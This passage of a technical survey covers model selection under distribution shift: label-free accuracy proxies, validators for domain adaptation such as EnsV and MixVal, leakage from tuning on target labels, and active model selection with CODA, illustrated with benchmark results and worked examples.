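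The benchmark does not include validation accuracy as a baseline, even though some scores use it, as thresholded confidence does to set its threshold. Thresholded confidence, the difference of confidences and agreement had correlations of 0.96 to 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. The nuclear norm, MaNo, feature dispersion and plain optimal transport, which do not use validation accuracy, had correlations of 0.15 to 0.36. Validation accuracy probably explains much of the first group's success on shifts like this one.

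Yu and colleagues also tested the calibration assumption behind agreement. The models' calibration error was much higher on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches than on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and other renditions. Yet agreement ranked the models better on the cells, with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R. Calibration is therefore not necessary for ranking, at least on these two datasets. If networks share half of their mistakes, disagreement may understate every model's error by a similar factor and still rank them correctly.

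Yu and colleagues do not report regret for the benchmark, but in two cases they examined just the models that a score ranked in about the top tenth. On one split of the background data, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 across all models but only 0.46 among those top-ranked models. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, MaNo's overall correlation was weak, but about 82 percent of the models it ranked in the top tenth belonged there.

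### Estimating accuracy and ranking models

A score can be good at estimating one model's accuracy but bad at choosing between models, or the reverse. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still ranks the models perfectly. If a method's errors are independent between models, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, it will rank an 81-percent model above an 80-percent one 64 percent of the time.

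Deng and colleagues tested twelve scores on estimating accuracy and ranking models. For estimation, they applied one model at a time to many differently altered test sets and measured how well a linear function of the score fitted the model's accuracies. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for thresholded confidence. For ranking, they applied many models to one target dataset. The average rank correlation was 0.883 for the nuclear norm and 0.760 for thresholded confidence. On tissue images from a new hospital, it was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for thresholded confidence.

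Deng and colleagues report much better results for the nuclear norm than *ODP-Bench* does. On ImageNet-V2, its correlation was 0.94 in their study and 0.26 in *ODP-Bench*, whereas thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.99 in both. The two studies used different pools of models, and Deng and colleagues' pool included 90 that match images to text.

Differences in how training scales the outputs could explain this sensitivity. In a two-class task, halving a model's raw output scores lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 but changes no predictions. Average confidence and the nuclear norm would then generally rank the model lower, but thresholded confidence would not, because its threshold falls along with the confidences. This problem does not arise when one model is applied to many test sets, because the scale is the same throughout.

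The nuclear norm also works best when the classes are roughly equally common. In Deng and colleagues' estimation tests, it became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one, while average confidence remained reliable.

### Validators for models adapted to the target

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the candidate models have already trained on the unlabelled target inputs. Some adaptation methods increase the confidence or nuclear norm of the model's predictions on those inputs, so a high score may show only that training met its objective. Researchers call the rules for selecting among such models validators.

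Deep embedded validation is importance-weighted validation with the weights computed from each candidate's internal features. Kaichao You and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2019 conference paper that they posted again in 2026. A second classifier learns to tell training-regime features from target features. Its output gives each validation example a weight w, the estimated odds that its features come from the target, corrected for the sizes of the two samples. The estimated target loss is

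mean(wℓ) + η(mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w)/Var(w),

where ℓ is the loss. The true mean weight is 1, so the added term is about zero on average but cancels some of the sampling noise.

Computing the weights from features makes them less extreme, but it can hide the failure the practitioner wants to find. If adaptation makes the two sets of features indistinguishable, every weight is 1 and the method becomes ordinary validation. In Chuang and colleagues' example from the theory section, it would estimate an error of zero for a model that gets every target label wrong.

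*Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents MixVal, which needs only target inputs. MixVal blends two inputs into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and blends the candidate's predicted labels for them in the same proportions. The score is the share of blends for which the candidate's new prediction matches the blended label. Pairs with the same predicted class test whether predictions are stable within a cluster, and pairs with different classes test whether the boundary lies in a gap between clusters. MixVal ranks the candidates on each test and picks the one with the best average rank. Because the blends are new inputs, the candidates were not trained directly on them during adaptation. But a candidate that consistently gives a whole cluster the wrong label can pass both tests.

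Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) propose EnsV in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. EnsV averages all candidates' predicted probabilities for each target input, takes the most probable class as that input's label, and chooses the candidate that matches these labels most often. Hu, Luo and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction has a lower log-loss than the worst candidate, and conclude that EnsV will never select that candidate.

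That conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. Five models classify 100 inputs into two classes, always with 90 percent confidence. One model is wrong on 30 inputs. The other four are each wrong on 20 of those 30, and at least two of them are wrong on every one of the 30. At least three of the five models are therefore wrong on each of these inputs, so the average is wrong on all 30. The first model matches the average on all 100 inputs, so EnsV selects it, even though its accuracy is 70 percent and the others' is 80 percent.

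Pseudo-label validation also creates substitute labels, but with a separately trained model. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) develops the idea for regression. One part of the labelled data trains candidates with different amounts of smoothing, and another part trains the labelling model. The method then selects the candidate whose predictions on the target inputs are closest to the substitute labels. Since bias in those labels does more harm than noise, *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) recommends smoothing the labelling model very little, which makes its predictions noisier but less biased. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* extends the approach to fine-tuning deep networks and reports that the substitute loss reliably tracked the target loss.

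### How often validators pick a poor model

Hu, Luo and colleagues compared EnsV with eight other validators. The table gives the number of standard adaptation tasks on which each validator picked the worst candidate. The last column gives the regret on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, averaged over six adaptation methods.

| Validator | Picked the worst | Regret, points |
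|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 16 of 110 | 4.5 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 15 of 110 | 3.9 |
| Deep embedded validation | 9 of 110 | 2.3 |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1.0 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 15 of 131 | 2.1 |
| Entropy and class balance | 9 of 131 | 1.9 |
| Neighbourhood density | 33 of 131 | 4.7 |
| Class correlation | 80 of 131 | 9.7 |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0.4 |

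Reverse validation treats a candidate's target predictions as labels, trains a model on them to predict in the training regime, and checks that model against the real labels there. It did nearly as well as EnsV but requires extra training. EnsV lost very little compared with the gap between the best and worst candidates, which averaged 10.5 points. On 17 tasks in which adaptation had no access to the original training data, selecting by lowest entropy chose the worst candidate 16 times, and EnsV never did. The comparison did not include MixVal and predates the 2026 work on pseudo-label validation.

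The validators ranked differently on another pool of models. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) trained ten adaptation methods on each of twelve pairs of image styles and saved 20 checkpoints per method, giving pools of 200. Ordinary validation had an average regret of 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 for lowest entropy and 17.5 for deep embedded validation, which lost 49 points on one task. EnsV averaged 2.0 and beat ordinary validation on eight of the twelve tasks. A method of their own, which also starts from the pool's consensus but estimates each candidate's accuracy class by class, averaged 1.1.

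Hu, Luo and colleagues typically varied one setting of one adaptation method, whereas these pools mixed methods and stages of training. Ordinary validation can reject a half-trained checkpoint, but it is less able to distinguish between candidates that have all learned the training regime well. EnsV was the only validator with lower average regret than ordinary validation in both studies.

EnsV did much worse than ordinary validation on the tissue images from a new hospital, with a regret of 13.1 points against 4.3. Agreement also failed on these images in *ODP-Bench*, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Both results would be explained if the models made the same mistakes. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, EnsV did better, with a regret of 0.9 points against 9.8 for ordinary validation. These comparisons tend to favour the alternatives to ordinary validation, because Kay and colleagues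 left out two tasks from the same collection, and ordinary validation was almost perfect on both.

### Choosing a checkpoint with five unlabelled images

*Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of when to stop training. Its method uses as few as five unlabelled target examples.

At each saved checkpoint, the method runs the validation images and the five target images through the network and summarises each layer's activations with four averages, such as the mean activation and the mean squared activation. Plotted over the course of training, each average at each layer gives two curves, one for the validation images and one for the target images. Further training is assumed to help in both regimes while the two curves rise and fall together, and to harm target accuracy once they begin to move in opposite directions.

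For every possible stopping point, the method computes the correlation between the curves separately for the training before and after that point. It multiplies each correlation by that period's share of the training time, then subtracts the later value from the earlier one. The layer's stopping point is where this difference is largest. In deep networks, the method averages the stopping points across layers, giving more weight to layers whose curves diverge strongly.

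Guiroy and colleagues tested this on a large image network trained on ImageNet, with eight target datasets. On four of them, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy did not have the highest target accuracy. The table gives target accuracies in percent.

| Target | Chosen by validation accuracy | Neural Coherence | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 35.75 | 36.34 | 37.72 |
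| Artistic renditions | 34.08 | 34.32 | 35.32 |
| Food | 41.72 | 43.80 | 44.45 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 19.46 | 21.13 | 21.40 |

On the other four, validation accuracy picked the best checkpoint, and Neural Coherence lost at most 0.34 points. Neural Coherence's average regret over all eight was about 0.5 points, against 1.0 for validation accuracy. Choosing by accuracy on five labelled target images gave 30.96 percent on the sketches, worse than either method, because so few labels give a very noisy estimate.

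In tests with smaller networks that learn new classes from a few examples, Neural Coherence closed an average of 48 percent of the gap between validation-based stopping and the best checkpoint. It closed 69 percent where the gap was large.

The method assumes that the best checkpoint for the target is no later than the best one for validation, so it can only recommend stopping at the same point or earlier. It also needs candidates in a natural order. These results do not show that it could choose between networks with different architectures, whose activations are not directly comparable.

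### Text and numerical predictions

The two text datasets in *ODP-Bench* are product reviews and online comments. Agreement had rank correlations of 0.81 on the reviews and 0.82 on the comments, and thresholded confidence had 0.75 and 0.81. The nuclear norm had 0.08 on the reviews and −0.78 on the comments. Most comments are not toxic, so a model that labels half of them toxic scores well on spread but is often wrong.

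Kay and colleagues also applied EnsV to pools of 82 to 109 published models on seven language tasks, such as judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Regret was between 1.0 and 5.3 points on six tasks and 14.8 on the seventh. The researchers had no training-regime data for these models, so they could not compare EnsV with ordinary validation. All these models choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results do not apply directly to models that write free text.

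Regression models usually output a number without class probabilities, so the confidence and matrix-norm scores can't be computed for them. Disagreement among predictions can still serve as a warning, as it did for Cham and colleagues' formulas, but it does not identify the best prediction.

Substitute labels give a ranking of the models, and the theory for kernel regression covers their use when the regimes overlap. Beyond the range of the labelled data, the labelling model has to extrapolate too. Suppose the true function is y = x, the labelled inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 3 and 4. A kernel model whose kernel is narrow and decays to zero with distance will label all the target inputs as roughly zero, however little smoothing it uses. The correct line has a mean squared error of 12.3 against those labels, while a constant prediction of 0.5 has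 an error of 0.25. The practitioner would therefore choose the constant, whose true error is 9.1.

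## When labelled target data enter the selection

One real label would have prevented the last mistake. At x = 3.5 the true value is 3.5, so the line has no error there and the constant is off by 3. Researchers who test selection methods usually have target labels, and some use a few of them to pick the final model, as Sahoo and colleagues did with 40 points. Kubalík and colleagues object that the target regime is then "no longer truly unseen", even if training never uses the labelled points. They add that selecting a model this way is of little use when nobody can take measurements there.

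They raise this objection against four earlier methods for learning equations, which they say always rely on labelled target points. That claim is too strong, because Sahoo and colleagues and Werner and colleagues also tested selection rules that need none. When target labels do decide the choice, they can mislead in two ways, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Inflated scores and narrower claims

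A model's accuracy looks too high when researchers report it on the same points they used to choose the model. Suppose 20 classifiers are each right on 70 percent of target inputs and make their mistakes independently. On 100 labelled points, each score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the highest score will be about 78.3 percent on average. The winner is still right on only 70 percent of new target inputs. With 1,000 points, the expected top score falls to 72.7 percent. Scoring the winner on target points that played no part in the choice removes the bias.

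However, more points from the same regime do not support a broader claim. In the cosine example, with labelled data between −1 and 1, suppose the pool contains the quartic 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 and a longer polynomial with the next two terms of the series. A practitioner measures some points between 1 and 2 and picks the longer polynomial, whose error there never exceeds 0.0003. More measurements between 1 and 2 would confirm this accuracy, but at x = 6 the polynomial is off by about 12.9. The measurements support a claim about inputs up to 2, a range the practitioner has now sampled. They do not show that the model extrapolates any further, or that the practitioner would have picked it without them. Values from theory, such as the near-zero force far from the magnet, don't raise this problem as long as the theory is right.

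### An audit of tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 models on two image-style datasets and three language tasks. For each of eight network types per dataset, they split the data into training, validation and test sets, trained 30 networks with random settings, and picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. They repeated this 30 times, with a new split each time. The table gives the difference in test accuracy between the two picks for three of the datasets. MNIST-1D contains short one-dimensional signals, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases.

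| Dataset | Average gap by network type, points | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |

These gaps are much smaller than the 8 points in the invented example, partly because the scores were less noisy. The test accuracy of the model picked by validation had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the network type and dataset, against 4.6 points for each score in the example. Another reason is that the same setting was often the best on both the validation and the test data, so tuning on the test set could not improve the result. Tuning on the test set also left the ranking of the network types almost unchanged, and the top type was the same on all five datasets. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice does little harm to a comparison if every method uses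 the test set in the same way, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

Fregonara and colleagues used a random search, which does not learn from earlier test results as a person or an adaptive search program would. Their validation and test data also came from the same distribution, so the test labels contained no kind of information that the validation labels lacked. Under a shift, however, target labels reveal which models work in the target regime. In DomainBed, selecting models with target labels raised accuracy on Terra Incognita by 5.5 points. The researchers selected models on one part of the hidden domain and scored them on another, so the gain was real, but it was available only to someone with target labels.

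### Less visible routes

Target labels can influence the choice of model even when the final selection rule doesn't use them. For example, Sahoo and colleagues tuned the weights in their label-free rule on the test problems.

Cross-validation on the test data can make it harder to notice that labelled target data entered the selection. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak et al. (2026) tuned two settings of a painting-recognition system on the 148 test queries. They chose the settings on one half, scored them on the other, and then swapped the halves. Their results were always within 0.33 points of the best score that any settings reached on all 148 queries, and they conclude that their tuning introduced no leakage. The small difference suggests that the scores were not inflated by much. But both scores used settings chosen with labelled test queries, so comparing them can't show how well the system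 would have done with settings chosen beforehand.

Labelled target data also enter the selection when researchers compute many proxies and recommend the one that best predicted target accuracy. If 40 useless, independent proxies each rank ten models, the best of them typically has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with target accuracy. Researchers can also use target results to decide whether high or low values of a proxy are better, or which range of hyperparameters to search. In *WOODS*, a set of ten benchmarks for data recorded over time, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) warn that searching a narrow range already known to work well on a test domain amounts to querying that domain through the researcher.

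The same problem can arise across many groups when they repeatedly use one benchmark. The evidence from ordinary image classification is fairly reassuring. Fregonara and colleagues cite studies that collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet images, but the models stayed in much the same order, and differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop. There is less reassurance for benchmarks with withheld domains. If hundreds of groups try methods on the same four drawing styles and publish the ones that do well, they have collectively selected methods for those styles, even if every group selects its own models by ordinary validation.

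Some groups use the target labels directly. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its method's hyperparameters on the target test set, following earlier papers, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects models by their accuracy on held-out data from the target domain.

### Early stopping and the WOODS rule

Early stopping on the target gives more candidates a chance to score well by luck. Twenty training runs with 50 saved states each give 1,000 candidates instead of 20. In the invented example, the expected top score would rise from 78.3 to about 84 percent if all the states made independent mistakes. Successive states of one network make similar mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

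DomainBed prevents this by checking only the final state of each run against the target labels. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues keep that rule for their synthetic data but consider it unsuitable for their real data. Nobody knows in advance how long a network needs to train on a real task, so they train past the point of overfitting, and the final state is usually not the best one. Instead, they use validation accuracy on the training domains to choose one state from each run, and then compare only those states on labelled target data, so a search with 20 runs still makes 20 target queries.

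On five real datasets, plain training averaged 68.3 percent accuracy under this rule, compared with 66.4 percent under ordinary validation. The largest gain was on sign-language videos of people absent from the training data, where accuracy rose from 53.4 to 58.2 percent.

The synthetic tasks contain a misleading cue that reverses in the target, as in Colored MNIST. When models were selected without target labels, every method scored about 10 percent. When they were selected with target labels, invariant risk minimization averaged 54.1 percent and plain training 23.7 percent. Each task has two classes, so guessing scores 50 percent, and invariant risk minimization reached only 50.6 and 52.7 percent on two of the three tasks. Selection with target labels had mostly picked models that ignored the cue but had learned little else.

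### Measuring the possible leakage

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu measures how much researchers could gain by using target labels to select a model. Yu takes the highest target accuracy among the models, subtracts the target accuracy of the model with the best validation accuracy, and calls the difference leakage. This difference is also the selection regret of ordinary validation, so a large value shows that target labels could improve selection, but not that anyone has used them. The value is also somewhat inflated, because the same test data are used to choose the model and to score it.

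As a remedy, Yu proposes testing each trained model on several target domains. To try this, Yu split the six domains in each of two datasets, DomainNet and NICO++ (photographs grouped by background), into two groups of three. Yu trained models on one group and tested them on the other, selecting a single setting for one, two or three target domains at a time. The table gives the leakage in percentage points.

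| Target domains | One at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

A single setting shared by several domains can't do better on average than the best separate setting for each. This measure can therefore never rise as domains are added, and only the size of its fall is informative. With three target domains, more than half of the leakage remained in three of the four groups. Using more domains also doesn't solve the second problem, because the result still describes only the domains that were sampled.

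### Pretraining on the target domain

Most image benchmarks start from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may include the kind of image that the benchmark treats as unseen. To check for this, Yu took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and compared two ways of training it further. Updating only the last layer relies heavily on the pretraining, while updating the whole network draws more on the benchmark's training domains. The table gives target accuracies in percent and a standard measure of how much the target images differ from ImageNet.

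| Target domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, product images | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On the targets closest to ImageNet, learning more from the training domains lowered accuracy. Yu concludes that much of the performance on those targets comes from the pretrained weights rather than from generalization from the training domains. Another possible explanation is that updating the whole network can damage good features, whether or not the pretraining data resembled the target. But the pattern across distances from ImageNet fits Yu's explanation well.

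Yu recommends comparing methods on networks that were pretrained without labels or not pretrained at all. On Office-Home, a network pretrained with labels reached 65.5 percent accuracy when all layers were updated and 67.9 percent when only the last layer was. With a network pretrained without labels, the figures were 57.3 and 43.4 percent, so updating only the last layer no longer had an advantage. Both figures were also lower than with labelled pretraining, so someone who just wants accurate predictions should keep the stronger pretrained network, as Yu acknowledges.

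Yu then compared ten training methods again, using the unlabelled pretraining and, on the two larger datasets, two target domains at a time. One method rose from seventh to second and another fell from third to eighth, but the same method came first in every comparison. The changes in rank look larger than they are because only 1.4 points separated fourth place from tenth in the new ranking. Yu also changed the pretraining, the number of target domains and the hyperparameter search together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

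The problem is larger for networks trained on images from across the web. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text, does unusually well on drawings and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this was because it had seen many of them in training. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used them to build and test classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches and paintings. Using a strict threshold, they found that at least 7.9 percent of a collection of 200 million training images, or about 16 million, were renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet was 0.4 percent.

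Earlier researchers had removed close copies of the test images from this collection and found that CLIP still generalized well. But at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included that domain. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

Later papers try to recover an unseen target for networks like this. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits the DomainBed target data by whether the pretrained network already matches each example well with its correct class name. This split needs target labels, so it is useful for evaluation but can't help a practitioner who has none. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) evaluates CLIP on 33 target datasets and uses unlearning, which makes a trained network forget part of what it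 learned, to imitate domains that it has never encountered.

### When some target labels are available

*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends target-label selection as the more realistic protocol, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first validating it on at least a little target data. This is a good argument where target labels are practical to obtain. A new hospital can ask a radiologist to label some scans, and it usually should, because label-free proxies sometimes have high regret. The task is then to use a small labelled sample from the target regime to choose a model. A fair comparison gives every method the same labels and includes the option of training on them. The argument does not apply to an engineer who can't run the machine at the higher load, or to anyone who has to predict next year's data now.

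Labelling a few randomly chosen inputs may not be enough to tell which good candidate is best. Suppose two classifiers give different answers on 15 percent of the inputs in a two-class task, and the better one is right on two thirds of those, which makes it 5 points more accurate. Picking it with 95 percent probability takes about 160 labels on randomly chosen inputs, but only about 22 if the practitioner labels just the inputs on which the two disagree. Labels on the other inputs don't help with the choice, because there the classifiers are both right or both wrong.

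Active model selection extends this idea to a whole pool. The method by Kay and colleagues, called CODA, keeps an estimate of each classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every predicted class for each true class. It works as follows:

1. It adds up the candidates' predictions to get a consensus label for every target input, and uses these labels for a first estimate of each confusion matrix.
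2. From the estimates and their uncertainty, it computes the probability that each candidate is the most accurate. Call this set of probabilities P.
3. For each unlabelled input x, it works out how P would change under every possible label, and asks a person to label the input with the largest expected gain in information.
4. It updates the confusion matrices with the true label and returns to the second step.

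The expected gain is

H(P) − Σ_c π(c|x) H(P_c),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, π(c|x) is the current probability that x belongs to class c, and P_c is what P would become if it did. At any point, the practitioner can stop and take the candidate with the highest probability of being best.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with images or text. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and more than 80 percent of the time it needed fewer than 100. Over the first 100 labels, it had lower total regret than five other methods on 18 of the tasks.

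Much of this success came from the consensus. On the twelve tasks with different image styles, the average regret was 1.1 points both before any labelling and after 50 labels, and fell to 0.6 points after 100. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on 100 randomly chosen labelled images gave an average regret of 1.3 points, slightly worse than the consensus did without labels.

CODA can also fail badly when one class is much more common than the others. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, its regret rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56 points after 100, because it had switched to a model that gave every sentence the same label. CODA had assumed the classes were more balanced than they were. When the task was to detect toxic comments, its regret after 100 labels was 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for random labelling.

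The labels that CODA requests give a poor estimate of the chosen model's accuracy, because CODA picks inputs to distinguish between the candidates. Labelling a separate random sample would give a better estimate, and would also have exposed the failure on the grammar task. CODA works only for classification. For numerical predictions, one can apply the same principle by taking measurements where the candidates disagree most relative to the noise, as with the single measurement at x = 2 that separated the cosine from its polynomial.

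### Safeguards

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to state when they have used target labels to select models, to limit access to those labels, and not to compare the results with those of methods tuned without them. Following this advice, Lu and colleagues report target-label selection alongside ordinary validation, and say that target-label selection is not a valid way to benchmark.

Limiting queries gives a method fewer chances to score well by luck, but it can also make the method look worse by leaving good settings untried. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest instead adding random noise to each target accuracy before the researcher sees it. Later choices then depend less on small differences specific to the test points, so the same points can be reused more often. With either measure, the selection still uses labelled data from the target regime.

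Fixing the selection rule in advance prevents several of the less visible ways that labelled target data can enter the selection. The rule has to specify the proxy, whether high or low values are better, the range of hyperparameters, and when training stops. Zaveri fixed the compromise rule for choosing image classifiers before testing it on two new datasets.

To support a claim about extrapolation, researchers also need data from a second target regime that they don't use until they have chosen a model. In the cosine example, the practitioner could select with the measurements between 1 and 2 and test the chosen model on others between 3 and 4. The longer polynomial would fail this test, because it is off by 0.26 at x = 4, about 26 times the noise. If the practitioner then picks another model because of this result, the measurements between 3 and 4 become selection data, and a new test would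 need measurements from beyond 4.
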